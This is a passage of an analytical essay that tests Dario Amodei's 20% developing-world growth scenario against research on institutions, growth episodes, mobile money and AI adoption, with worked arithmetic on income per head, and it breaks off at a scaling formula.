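# Could AI bring 20% annual growth to developing countries? Dario Amodei's scenario and the institutional objections

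## What Amodei claimed, and what 20% growth would mean

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei described a "dream scenario" of 20% annual growth in the developing world. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and his essay sketches what advanced AI could do for the world if people avoid its dangers. Growth here means the yearly rise in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. India is the fastest-growing major economy, and its growth has averaged between 6.5 and 7.7% a year across the periods since 1993, according to the Federal Reserve's *India and the Global Economy* (2026). The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that Vietnam, one of the strongest recent performers, grew by 7% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Amodei's figure is roughly two and a half to three times these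 rates, and he applies it to the developing world as a whole.

### The economic passage

The scenario begins with what Amodei calls powerful AI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In 2024 he thought such a system could come as early as 2026, or much later. His guesses about the economy cover the 5 to 10 years after it comes, so they aren't tied to specific calendar years.

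Amodei's precedent is East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10% a year in the last decades of the 20th century. He credits human planners who pulled "a few key levers", such as promoting export industries and avoiding reliance on natural resources. He finds it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or beat that record. In his scenario, better economic decisions would supply the first ten of the 20 percentage points.

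The other ten points come from technology that AI helped invent and that spreads by itself. Amodei has in mind cheaper energy, transport drones, better building materials and logistics, and above all medicine. A workforce free of malaria, AIDS and parasitic worms would produce far more. As an example of technology spreading this way, he points to mobile phones, which reached sub-Saharan Africa through ordinary markets, without philanthropy.

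Only the first of these figures is backed by a historical growth rate. Amodei offers no calculation for the ten points from technology, and the phone example shows how fast a device spread, not how much it added to output. East Asia's 10% was the total growth of economies that were importing foreign machinery and methods on a huge scale, so it already includes a large contribution from the spread of technology. Crediting all of it to good decisions and then adding another 10% for technology risks counting some of technology's contribution twice.

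Amodei hedges the passage heavily. He calls himself an "informed amateur" in development economics and says he is less confident that AI can fix poverty than that it can invent things, because economies face so many human constraints. He doubts that an AI could run an economy centrally, and he thinks governments should not hand economic policy over to one even if it could. He describes corruption as a vicious circle in which graft and poverty worsen each other, and writes that any AI-driven plan has to account for it and for weak institutions. He also worries that automation could make things harder for countries that have not yet industrialised. Governments would have to want the AI advisers, and he expects some to be sceptical. He describes the 20% as "perhaps a goal to aim for" and "not what happens by default".

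### The institutional objection

The main objection to Amodei's scenario comes from development economists' decades of work on why poor countries stay poor, most of which does not refer to him. They argue that a shortage of intelligence is seldom what holds these countries back. Poor countries have long had access to advice on how to grow, but many lack a government able and willing to act on it, and firms and workers able to use new techniques.

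The case for optimism rests on catch-up growth, in which a poorer country grows fast by adopting techniques and capital already in use in richer ones. A country opening its first modern garment factories, for example, can buy sewing machines developed elsewhere long ago. The United States is a frontier economy, meaning it already uses the most productive techniques available, so it has to wait for someone to invent better ones. But many poor countries could have bought the same machines and still haven't caught up, and economists have several explanations for this.

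Institutions are the formal and informal rules that govern political and economic life. A farmer without secure title to a field, whom a local official could evict next spring, will plant a quick crop instead of fruit trees that take years to bear, however good the advice about trees. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, such as getting a teacher into every village school after a ministry decrees that each must have one. Absorptive capacity refers to the skills, infrastructure, management and organisation that let a country use new technology or investment productively. A rural clinic gains very little from a modern scanner if it has no steady electricity and no technician to run it.

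In each of these cases, the obstacle would remain even with a brilliant adviser. Economists call the obstacle that holds growth back at a given moment the binding constraint, and relaxing other constraints achieves little until that one is relaxed. Amodei reasons in much the same way. Early in the essay he proposes considering the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task gains from more intelligence when other things are in short supply, and he compares the situation to an air force that has pilots but no planes. His list of things that could be in short supply includes "constraints from humans". He expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around the other constraints, slowly at first and then increasingly, so his dispute with the pessimists is largely about whether 5 to 10 years is long enough for that to happen in courts, tax offices and school systems.

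### The arithmetic

Suppose the growth did happen. An economy growing at 20% a year is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times as large after five years, and 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as large after ten. Income per head rises more slowly if the population is growing too. With a starting income *y* and population growth *n*, GDP per head after *t* years is

*y* × (1.20 / (1 + *n*))ᵗ

Amodei writes that 20% growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present GDP per head in 5 to 10 years. He puts the region's starting point at about $2,000. If the population stayed constant, 20% growth would raise that to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's GDP per head was $13,303 in 2024, according to the World Bank's *China* data page. The region would therefore nearly reach China's level in ten years, but reaching it in five would take growth of about 46% a year.

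But Africa's population is growing by more than 2% a year. *Sub-Saharan Africa continues to dominate the list of poorest countries*, from Portugal Global, gives this as the reason income per head has risen far more slowly than GDP. At 2.5% population growth, $2,000 per head becomes about $9,700 after ten years, and the region needs twelve years to reach China's level. The $2,000 starting figure is also generous, since the World Bank's *Sub-Saharan Africa (IDA & IBRD countries)* page shows $1,533 per head in 2024. Starting from $1,533, with the same population growth, the region would have about $7,400 per head after ten years and reach China's current level after nearly fourteen. Amodei's first comparison is therefore somewhat optimistic but in the right range, if one accepts his 20% growth rate.

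In his second, bolder comparison, Amodei writes that the same growth would lift much of the rest of the developing world above the current US level. Using his figure of $75,000 per head for the United States, a country would have to start near $12,100 per head to reach that level in ten years, or near $30,000 to reach it in five. At market exchange rates, China and Malaysia start high enough to do it in ten years, but Thailand (about $8,000), Indonesia, Vietnam, the Philippines and India do not.

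The result changes a good deal when incomes are adjusted for local prices. A haircut costs much less in Delhi than in New York, so converting Indian incomes at the market exchange rate understates what Indians can buy. Economists correct for this with purchasing power parity (PPP), which values each country's output at a common set of prices. The table applies ten years of 20% growth to India and Vietnam on both measures, assuming constant population. The PPP starting points are the World Bank's latest estimates.

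| GDP per head | India, start | India, after 10 years | Vietnam, start | Vietnam, after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | about $2,700 | $16,700 | about $5,100 | $31,600 |
| Adjusted for local prices (PPP) | $11,700 | $72,700 | $18,100 | $112,000 |

At market exchange rates, neither Vietnam nor India gets halfway to $75,000. At local prices (PPP), Vietnam passes it easily and India falls just short. The US figure has risen since Amodei wrote, to about $90,000 according to the World Bank, which raises the starting point a country needs to about $14,500. Vietnam, Indonesia, Egypt, Brazil and Mexico are still above that at PPP, but India, Pakistan and Bangladesh are not. Amodei's phrase "much of the rest of the developing world" is therefore fair at PPP but not at market rates, and his $2,000 figure for Africa is at market rates. PPP better reflects how people live,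 but market rates matter more for what a country can buy abroad, including the machinery and computing power that growth this fast would presumably require.

Parts of Africa also look closer to catching up after the price adjustment. Kenya, at about $6,600 on the PPP measure, would pass China's current $29,300 within ten years, even with its population growing by 2.5% a year. Ethiopia, at about $3,300, would reach roughly half of China's current level in that time.

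All these starting figures are uncertain. The World Bank's *April 2026 India Development Update Executive Summary* (2026) explains that India's nominal GDP fell when the national accounts were recalculated in February 2026, after statisticians reassessed the size of the informal economy. Togo moved up an income class this year mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7%, which raised the World Bank's figure for income per head without any extra output. Errors of that size could put India on either side of the $75,000 line, but they amount to less than a year of growth at 20%, so they hardly change the overall conclusion.

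Reaching today's US income is also different from catching up with the United States, whose income would keep growing. Amodei has wondered whether AI could bring rich countries 10% growth. If it did, US income would rise from $75,000 to about $195,000 in ten years. An African economy that grew from $2,000 to $12,400 over the same period would move from under 3% of the US level to a little over 6%. Amodei concedes in the essay that poorer countries will not close the whole gap, at least at first.

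### The India remark

Amodei returned to the subject on 19 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, where he appeared with Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the IT company Infosys and architect of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. The moderator asked him what *Machines of Loving Grace* would look like if he rewrote it for India. Digital Watch's transcript, *Fireside Conversation* (2026), records him saying that India was one of the few places where he wondered whether there could be "20 or 25 percent growth". He added that this sounds absurd and is unknown anywhere in the world. Small oil producers are an exception: Guyana grew faster than that for several years after its offshore wells opened. Amodei had raised the possibility as a question, and Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026) kept his wording, but Business Today (2026) called the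 remark a "very ambitious prediction".

Amodei's scenario depends on India's large room for catch-up growth, its technical ability and its eagerness to adopt AI. He thought the base ingredients were mostly present and that AI could "tie them together". India clearly has room to catch up, since its income per head is about 13% of the American level even after adjusting for lower prices in India. As evidence of technical ability and eagerness to adopt AI, he cited the use of his own company's product, Claude. Indians devote an unusually large share of their Claude use to programming and mathematics, and Indian use had doubled in four months. This is decent evidence about software developers, but weak evidence about the farms, small workshops and government offices where most of any 20% growth would have to come from.

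A country may also be eager to build AI computing capacity but unable to use all of it. In October 2026 Ankit Tiwari and Reva Goujon reported in Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* that India was building this capacity faster than it could use it, and that much of the domestic capacity stood idle despite subsidised prices. If they are right, India is already short of absorptive capacity in the industry where its technical talent is deepest.

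Amodei himself raised the problem of slow adoption, at the summit and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that same month. He told the summit that even if the technology stopped improving, its economic effect could be much larger than it is, because enterprises take time to adopt new tools. He thought this was even more true of the developing world.

When the moderator asked Nilekani how governments could unlock such growth, he replied, "If I get 10, I'll be happy." He said that spreading a technology to a billion people takes institutions, policymaking, negotiation with incumbents and trust (also reported in Voice&Data, 2026). He thought practice speeds up the process. An AI service for farmers took nine months to set up in the state of Maharashtra, a version for Ethiopia took three months, and one for Indian dairy farming took three weeks. He gave no figures for what the farmers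 gained.

Even Nilekani's 10% growth would multiply India's output by 2.6 in a decade, compared with 6.2 at 20% and 9.3 at 25%. Other estimates are far lower. In Business Standard's interview *AI gains may translate into income growth in 5 years for India* (2026), Tom Orlik, chief economist of Bloomberg Economics, said AI productivity gains could add up to 0.9 percentage points to India's annual growth. Added to 7% growth, the full 0.9 points would leave the economy about 9% larger after ten years than it would otherwise be.

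## Evidence from history: growth, institutions and the quality of government

Half of the 20% in Amodei's scenario comes from better economic decisions, and his precedent for that half is East Asia's growth of about 10% a year. Very few countries have sustained even that pace. Eric Werker (2012), in *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences*, searched national accounts from 1960 to 2010 for countries whose GDP grew by an average of at least 10% a year over eight years or more. He found 33 such episodes, each in a different country. China's lasted 33 years, while those of Japan, Hong Kong and Singapore lasted 8 to 13 years and came near the start of their rise. South Korea had no such episode.

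Reforms were a cause of 13 of the 33 episodes, natural resources of 17 and recovery from conflict of nine (some episodes had several causes). The reform episodes most resemble what Amodei has in mind.

Growth above 20% has come mostly from oil and from recovery after war. Guyana's output rose by more than 60% in 2022. As Werker explains, GDP includes the market value of the oil a country pumps, so a new oilfield raises GDP even if farms, shops and offices produce no more than before. This growth ends when oil production levels off. Equatorial Guinea is on his list for 1989 to 2010, but its economy has shrunk in most years since 2013. Rebounds after war are just as misleading. Rwanda's GDP fell by about half in 1994, the year of the genocide, and rose by about a third in 1995 as people went back to work on existing land. An AI adviser can't supply an oilfield, and a country can rebound only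 if its economy has first collapsed.

### How long fast growth lasts

Smaller accelerations are fairly common. In *Growth Accelerations* (2005), Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik looked for them in 106 countries between 1957 and 1992. They counted an acceleration if a country's growth in income per head rose by at least two percentage points and averaged at least 3.5% a year for eight years, and if its output passed its earlier peak, which excludes simple recoveries. They found 83 accelerations in 60 countries, and estimated that a typical country has about a 25% chance of starting one in any decade. Growth rose by 4.7 points on average, while a country now growing at 4% would need a rise of 16 points to reach 20%.

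Hausmann and colleagues could follow 69 of the accelerations for another ten years. Just over half of these, 37, were followed by continued growth above 2% a year, 16 by slower growth and 16 by decline.

Their findings on reform give reason to doubt that AI finance ministers could reliably start growth accelerations through good policy. Fewer than one in five economic liberalisations, in which a country opens to trade and loosens state control of the economy, led to an acceleration, and about 85% of accelerations happened without a liberalisation. Even with trade shocks and changes of regime included, their statistical model gave the accelerations that did happen only a 10% chance. Reform was more useful for predicting which accelerations would last than when one would start.

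If human economists can't tell what sets off growth, a much better economist might find causes they have missed, which would support Amodei's optimism. Growth may also start for reasons no adviser controls, such as luck or a shift in political power. The historical data don't show which explanation is right.

Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers (2013), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, found that countries' growth in one decade explained only 6 to 13% of the variation in their growth in the next. They also divided each country's history into episodes of at least eight years and found 28 in which income per head grew by more than 6% a year. These typically lasted nine years, and growth afterwards fell to 2.1%, close to the world average. The fastest growth was 9.8% a year, in Trinidad and Tobago during a gas boom. By comparison, in a country whose population rises by 2.5% a year,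 20% GDP growth means about 17% growth per head.

This is a statistical pattern, and Pritchett and Summers acknowledge that they are more certain that fast growth slows than about why or when it does. In 2013 their equations implied that income per head would grow by about 3.9% a year in China and 3 to 4% in India over the next two decades. China's growth has since slowed from about 10% to about 5%. But India's economy has grown by 6.5% or more a year while its population has grown by about 1%, so its growth per head has been well above what they expected. All the episodes they studied predate powerful AI, so they can show how large the effect of a new cause of growth would have to be, but can't rule one out.

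Slumps greatly reduce average growth in poorer countries. According to Pritchett and Summers, countries with incomes between $2,000 and $5,000 per head grew by 5.4% a year when they were growing, faster than rich countries. But they shrank in about a third of all years, by an average of 4.75%. On these figures, an AI central banker that prevented every slump would raise average growth per head from about 2% to about 5.4% a year. That would transform a poor country within a generation, but it is about a third of the rate Amodei's scenario needs.

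### Do institutions come first?

Many economists blame institutions for both the slumps and poverty in general. Where courts, parliaments and other checks are weak, powerful people can get rich by seizing property, and they use their wealth to keep those checks weak.

It is hard to prove that institutions cause wealth. Rich countries can afford better courts, so wealth and good institutions would go together even if the wealth came first. To get around this problem, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, needed a factor that had shaped institutions long ago but had no other influence on income today. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), they used the death rates of European settlers.

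Where Europeans could survive, as in Australia and New Zealand, they settled in large numbers and demanded the property rights and limits on government they knew from home. Where malaria and yellow fever killed them, colonial powers tended to set up "extractive states", such as the Belgian Congo, whose main purpose was to ship wealth out. In Sierra Leone, 72% of one company's European settlers died in their first year. Many of these colonial institutions outlived colonial rule. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore gathered death rates for soldiers, sailors and bishops from the 17th to the 19th century and estimated two equations, shown here without the control variables:

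institutions = *a* + *b* × log(settler mortality)

log(income per head) = *c* + *d* × (institutions as predicted from mortality)

Acemoglu and colleagues measured institutions with an index of the risk that a government will seize private investment. To estimate the effect on income, they used only the part of institutional quality that old death rates predict, because a country's present wealth can't have caused those death rates. The estimated effect was large enough that, with Chile's institutions, Nigeria could become up to seven times as rich in the long run. Growth of 20% a year would produce the same gain in under eleven years. In the working-paper version, they attributed about three-quarters of the income differences between former colonies to institutions.

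The method works only if old death rates affect today's incomes only through institutions. Malaria is the obvious worry, since it could keep a country poor directly. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that the diseases that killed Europeans did much less harm to local adults, who had built up immunity. Local troops in Bengal and Madras died at a rate of 11 to 13 per 1,000 a year, compared with 70 to 170 for British troops there.

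The main criticism concerns the data. David Albouy (2012) pointed out that the paper assigned 36 of its 64 countries mortality rates from other countries, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. It also mixed figures for labourers, bishops and soldiers on campaign, who faced very different risks, in a way that favoured the theory. After correcting for these problems, Albouy no longer found a robust link between settler deaths and property rights. In *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied that he had discarded almost 60% of their sample without good reason. They agreed that some extreme mortality figures were a problem, but found that limiting the influence of those figures strengthened the result.

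The exchange leaves the sevenfold figure uncertain. Other research supports the broader claim that institutions have long-lasting effects, including evidence that forced labour under Spanish rule still affects the economies of regions of Peru and Bolivia.

Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004) argue in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* that human capital, meaning people's education and skills, is a more basic source of growth than political institutions. In their account, poor countries escape poverty through good policies, often under dictators, and improve their political institutions afterwards. They also object to the usual measures of institutions. An index of expropriation risk, for example, improves whether courts restrain a ruler or an unrestrained ruler chooses to leave property alone.

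Both sides use Korea as an example. Acemoglu and colleagues emphasize that the North stagnated under collective ownership while the South prospered with private property. Glaeser and colleagues see two dictatorships until 1980, with the South's choosing much better policies.

China's growth doesn't fully fit either side's argument. Its leaders produced the longest boom on record without independent courts or competitive elections, which is hard to reconcile with the view that growth requires limits on rulers first. But they did it partly by letting farming households keep what they grew beyond a quota, from the late 1970s, and later by allowing private firms. These changes gave people some of the security that Acemoglu and colleagues consider essential. A country that relies on unchecked rulers also has no protection from their bad choices. The same party's policies had caused a famine that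 killed tens of millions around 1960.

Pritchett and Summers suggest that countries with weak law can grow fast when officials give favoured firms informal deals that are more profitable and more secure than anything a typical firm in a rich country enjoys. When the politics shift, those deals can collapse, and growth with them. Pritchett and Summers conclude that institutions explain how rich a country is in the long run much better than they explain when a boom begins. Consistent with this, the countries with double-digit growth on Werker's list had weaker property rights on average than countries growing at 6 or 7%, although the many oil states on the list account for some of the gap.

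Amodei's scenario is more plausible if Glaeser and colleagues are right, because a country could then grow fast long before its courts and parliament improved, provided its ruler chose good policies.

### Why governments leave good advice unused

Rulers may profit from bad policy. A minister whose brother holds the only licence to import cement already knows that ending the monopoly would make houses cheaper. An AI that proved this with a better model would tell him nothing new, and he would still lose money by ending the monopoly.

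Other governments want to act but lack the state capacity. *Looking Like a State* (2013), by Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews, describes how governments adopt the outward form of capable states without the function, which it calls "isomorphic mimicry". A government might, for example, set up an anti-corruption commission with a model law and a new building, but never let it prosecute anyone important. Donors see signs of progress and keep paying, so the government faces little pressure to make the commission work.

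Pritchett and his coauthors estimated that countries like Haiti or Liberia would need many decades to reach even India's level of state capability, and thousands of years to reach Singapore's. These estimates extend slow recent trends, and Pritchett's own work on growth shows that such trends can be poor predictors. Singapore and South Korea built capable states within a generation or two, though that is still far longer than the 5 to 10 years in Amodei's scenario.

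India, where Amodei wondered about growth of 20 or 25%, has a far more capable state than Haiti, but its government still worries about state capacity. A section of its *Economic Survey 2025–26* is headed "Why is State Capacity the binding constraint today?" The government's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, told the India AI Impact Summit, three days before Amodei spoke there, that combining AI adoption with mass employment "will require state capacity", along with urgency and political will, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Adoption Requires Commitment, Won't 'Just Happen By Drift'*. According to a summary by SuperKalam (2026), an exam-preparation site, he described AI as a stress test for India's state capacity.

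Amodei replies to the pessimists that many countries have gone from poor to rich, and that the decisions involved "exhibit high returns to intelligence". This addresses the objection insofar as it concerns knowledge, since choosing which industries to support or when to let a currency fall is hard, and very able people have got it wrong. It is a weaker answer to the problem of rulers who profit from bad policy, or agencies that can't carry out good policy. The East Asian planners he admires worked for governments that wanted growth and had civil services able to pursue it, so their record shows what intelligence adds when a country already has both.

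But intelligence can also help with the politics. When China began to free its prices in the 1980s, planners kept the old quotas at the old prices and let farms and factories sell anything extra at market prices. People who benefited from the plan lost little, so they had less reason to resist. A capable AI might design many bargains of this kind, and Amodei mentions interventions that "get around the human constraints". Each bargain would still need a ruler who wanted it and officials who could keep to it.

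Albert Schram (2024) replied to Amodei's essay four weeks later in a blog post, *The AI Development Fallacy*. He argues that corruption and weak governance are the problems technology is least able to solve, and that development economists' grand plans have disappointed for decades, from the Green Revolution to structural adjustment. Structural adjustment supports his case fairly well. In the 1980s and 1990s, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank lent to governments on condition that they reform, and many took the money but carried out only some of the reforms. The Green Revolution is a poor example, because its new varieties of wheat and rice greatly raised harvests across much of Asia, including in countries with weak institutions. Schram also treats the 20% as Amodei's prediction, but the essay presents it as a goal and warns about corruption.

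### Could AI make governments more capable?

If weak agencies are the obstacle, AI might strengthen them directly. Amodei imagines an AI that helps people claim everything the law entitles them to and comply with confusing rules, although he is less confident about this than about AI's power to reduce poverty. A tax office with too few auditors could use software to check every return.

Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) finds such tools promising mainly where institutions already work reasonably well. AI can flag a suspicious tax return or an inflated government contract, but officials still have to pursue the company, even if its owner is related to the president. Where they are unwilling to, the researchers expect more isomorphic mimicry, with governments adopting modern software but working no better.

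Measured results are scarce, but one comes from an Indian state's tax department. Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, trained a machine-learning model on tax returns to find bogus firms, which exist only on paper and help real firms evade tax. Inspectors visited firms the model flagged, while the researchers held back a random group for comparison. The model was good at finding bogus firms, but the inspections did not significantly increase the number of registrations the department cancelled or the tax it recovered, partly because the department struggled to fit the tool into its existing procedures. A modern AI agent could do more of the paperwork, but it would still depend on the department to act.

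Rethink Priorities also considers what made East Asian governments effective. Officials in South Korea and Taiwan were independent enough to resist capture by business, but close enough to know what firms needed. Automated checks could support that independence by leaving officials less room to grant favours. Their relationships with business took decades to build, and the researchers doubt that AI can speed up that process much.

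They are more worried about what AI does to rulers' incentives. Some authoritarian governments have tolerated reform because growth kept the public content. Facial recognition and automated monitoring of social media make a discontented public easier to control, so a ruler has less need to deliver growth. Amodei shares the concern about surveillance, which he calls a major tool of autocrats. Rulers have also had to invest in schools and roads because they needed productive workers, and those workers could demand better government in return. Automation could weaken both the incentive to invest and the workers' leverage. Demand for the minerals used in AI hardware also gives some rulers income that doesn't depend on their citizens. After Myanmar's 2021 coup, rare-earth mining boomed and helped to finance the military regime.

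These arguments are about incentives, and Rethink Priorities does not measure the size of the effects. It also does not consider superintelligence, so some of its conclusions may not apply to AI as capable as Amodei imagines. Millions of expert-level AI workers could fill many of the gaps in a weak civil service, which would make the objection about agencies much less convincing. But the same AI would strengthen the objection about rulers, because it would make surveillance even cheaper and human workers easier to do without.

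## Evidence from technology in use: how far phones and AI tools have raised output

The other half of the 20% in Amodei's scenario comes from technology that spreads by itself. New technology now reaches poor countries quickly, but they have tended to use it much less than rich countries do. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) measured both patterns for 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries.

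They distinguish a technology's adoption lag, the number of years between its invention and its arrival in a country, from its intensity of use, how widely people there use it after it arrives. A country that built its first power station in 1900 had a short adoption lag for electricity, but its intensity of use is low if most of its villages still have no power.

Records often don't show when a technology first arrived, so Comin and Mestieri infer the date from the way its use grew. In simplified form, their model is

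log(use) = *a* + *f*(*t* − *D*)

Here *use* is the amount of the technology in use (adjusted for the country's income), *t* is the year and *D* is the year the technology arrived. The curve *f* has the same shape in every country, rising steeply at first and then flattening. A country still on the steep part must have received the technology recently, so the bend in the curve gives *D*. The height of the curve gives *a*, the intensity of use. If two countries got the telephone in the same year, their curves bend at the same time, but one may lie far below the other.

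Poor countries now adopt new technologies closer behind rich ones than they once did, but the gap in how intensively the two groups use them has widened. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* estimates that lower-income countries took up the steam engine after a delay of about 80 years, electricity after 40, and computers and the internet after 20. Comin and Mestieri conclude that late adoption explains a significant part of the growing income gap between countries in the 19th century, and that low intensity of use explains the growing gap in the 20th. In an earlier working paper, they attributed 80% of the divergence since 1820 to both factors combined.

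These shares come from a model in which technology drives productivity, and they don't explain why poor countries use technology less. Weak institutions or poor schooling could be the underlying cause. But the history suggests that AI's fast arrival is a weak predictor of how much it will raise incomes. Middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. That is a very short lag, but it doesn't show how intensively those countries will use AI.

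### What mobile phones did for Africa

Mobile phones, Amodei's example, spread quickly in sub-Saharan Africa, from about two subscriptions per 100 people in 2000 to more than 80 two decades later, although most people there had never had a landline. At least for households, the evidence contradicts Schram's claim, in his reply to Amodei, that the phones had almost no effect.

The best-known studies concern M-Pesa, a Kenyan service launched in 2007 that lets people send money by text message and withdraw cash from local agents, often shopkeepers. In *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs*, William Jack and Tavneet Suri (2014) followed Kenyan households through misfortunes such as illness and job loss. Households without M-Pesa cut their consumption by 7% when these occurred, while users did not cut theirs, largely because friends and relatives could send them money.

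In *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016), Suri and Jack compared households that gained many M-Pesa agents within a kilometre of home between 2008 and 2010 with households that gained few, and surveyed them again in 2014. They estimated that the service had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenyan households, out of poverty and had helped 185,000 women move from farming into business. The comparison could overstate the effect if agents chose places that were about to prosper anyway. Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere (2019) objected that the study overlooked new businesses that failed or took customers from existing ones.

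An experiment in Bangladesh avoids the problem of where agents settle. In *Poverty and Migration in the Digital Age*, Jean Lee, Jonathan Morduch and colleagues (2021) studied 815 pairs of poor rural households and relatives who had moved to the city, and taught a randomly chosen group of the pairs to use mobile banking. After a year, rural consumption had risen by 7.5% among active users and extreme poverty had fallen, but the migrants who sent the money reported worse health.

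These gains in welfare are large, but most of them do not raise national output. When a son in Nairobi sends $20 to his mother after a bad harvest, she eats better and he has $20 less, but Kenya's GDP hardly changes. Output does rise if a woman earns more from a shop than she did from farming, but the 185,000 women who changed occupation were only about 1% of Kenya's workforce. Output also rises if phones help traders find the markets where food is scarce. Jenny Aker (2010) found that mobile coverage in Niger reduced differences in grain prices between markets by 10 to 16%.

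The effect of phones is hard to find in national growth figures. *The Impact of Telecoms on Economic Growth in Developing Countries* (Leonard Waverman, Meloria Meschi and Melvyn Fuss, 2005) estimated that ten more mobile phones per 100 people were associated with about 0.6 percentage points of extra annual growth in income per head. If that relationship had held, the phones Africa added after 2000 would have raised its growth by more than four percentage points. But the region's income per head grew by about 2.5% a year until 2014 and has hardly grown since, though phones kept spreading. Kenya, the world leader in mobile money, grew by 4 to 5% a year in the decade after M-Pesa's launch. Ethiopia, which had a state telephone monopoly and almost no mobile money, grew about twice as fast by official figures.

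Growth in both countries had many other causes, so phones may still have helped. But a contribution near ten percentage points a year would be hard to miss, and no effect that large appears. Schram is wrong about household welfare but closer to the truth about national growth.

### Who uses AI in 2026

AI has the same gap in intensity of use. Microsoft publishes the broadest estimates, which give the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, in a given period. Digital Watch's *Worldwide AI adoption surges, new report shows* cites Microsoft's May 2026 figures of 27.5% in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and 15.4% elsewhere. An earlier Microsoft report gave 24.7% and 14.1%. The gap grew by 1.5 percentage points, though the ratio hardly changed.

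The estimates start from activity on Microsoft's own products and are then adjusted for people who have no computer or use a phone instead (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *AI Diffusion Technical Report*, 2025). Most of the measurements come from computers running Windows (The Star, *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*, 2026), so the figures are least certain for the poorest countries, where most people go online by phone.

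The World Bank used web traffic to estimate the share of internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025.

| Country income group | Share of internet users using ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| High income | nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle income | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle income | 4.7% |
| Low income | 0.7% |

The upper-middle-income figure is too low because the traffic data largely miss China, and the high-income figure is inflated by people with several devices. But neither problem could explain a gap of about 36 to one between the richest and poorest groups. The gap across whole populations is even wider, because fewer people in poor countries are online.

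Businesses in middle-income countries are closer to those in rich ones in their use of AI. The World Bank surveyed about 3,800 firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. On average, 20% had recently used a chatbot in their work, compared with 34% in the United States. For more advanced uses, such as AI agents or automated workflows, the figures were 10% and 24%. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that mainly keep handwritten records used AI in some form, so firms can start using AI before they digitize their records.

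The survey covers only registered firms outside farming. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed.

Firms that didn't use AI most often cited its cost or their lack of knowledge about it. Well-managed firms, exporters and firms with a record of innovation were more likely to use it, as one would expect if the constraint is firms' capacity to absorb new technology. Officials in poorer countries said the main obstacles to using AI in government services were a lack of skills among citizens and staff, poor internet connections and weak support for local languages. Within government offices, their main problem was missing or poor-quality data. About a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no regular electricity, and two-thirds have no consistent internet access.

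### What happened when people used the tools

One of the first careful trials of a chatbot in a poor country took place in Kenya in 2023. Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave a random selection of 640 small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. They found no clear average effect on revenue and profit, but owners who had been doing well gained just over 15%, while those who had been doing badly lost about 8%. The World Bank explains that the weaker owners tended to follow generic advice even when it didn't suit their business, while the stronger ones asked for advice tailored to it.

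The adviser ran on GPT-4, which is far weaker than the models of 2026, so a newer model might give struggling owners better advice. Later evidence suggests that showing firms where AI fits into their work also helps. In a study of more than 500 start-ups in middle- and high-income countries, summarised by the World Bank, founders who learned how other firms had used AI found more uses for it, and their revenues almost doubled. But start-up founders in a business programme are very different from market traders, and a few very successful firms can raise average revenue.

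Trials in education and health have been more encouraging. Martín De Simone, Federico Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested a six-week after-school programme with about 800 secondary students in Benin City, Nigeria. Students who won a place by lottery practised English with Microsoft Copilot, guided by a teacher. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, enough to lift an average student above about 59% of that group. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra teaching.

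*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Robert Korom, Sarah Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without the tool. Their patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, helped run the study.

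The World Bank cites AI monsoon forecasts that help farmers in the Indian state of Telangana decide what to plant and how much to spend before the rains come. Some farmers responded by spending up to a third more on their farms, and others ended up with as much as $560 in net savings. These results show that farmers trusted the forecasts enough to act on them, but neither figure measures how much they harvested.

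### From a successful trial to national growth

A simple formula shows how far such gains can go:

rise in national output ≈ *s* × *u* × *g*

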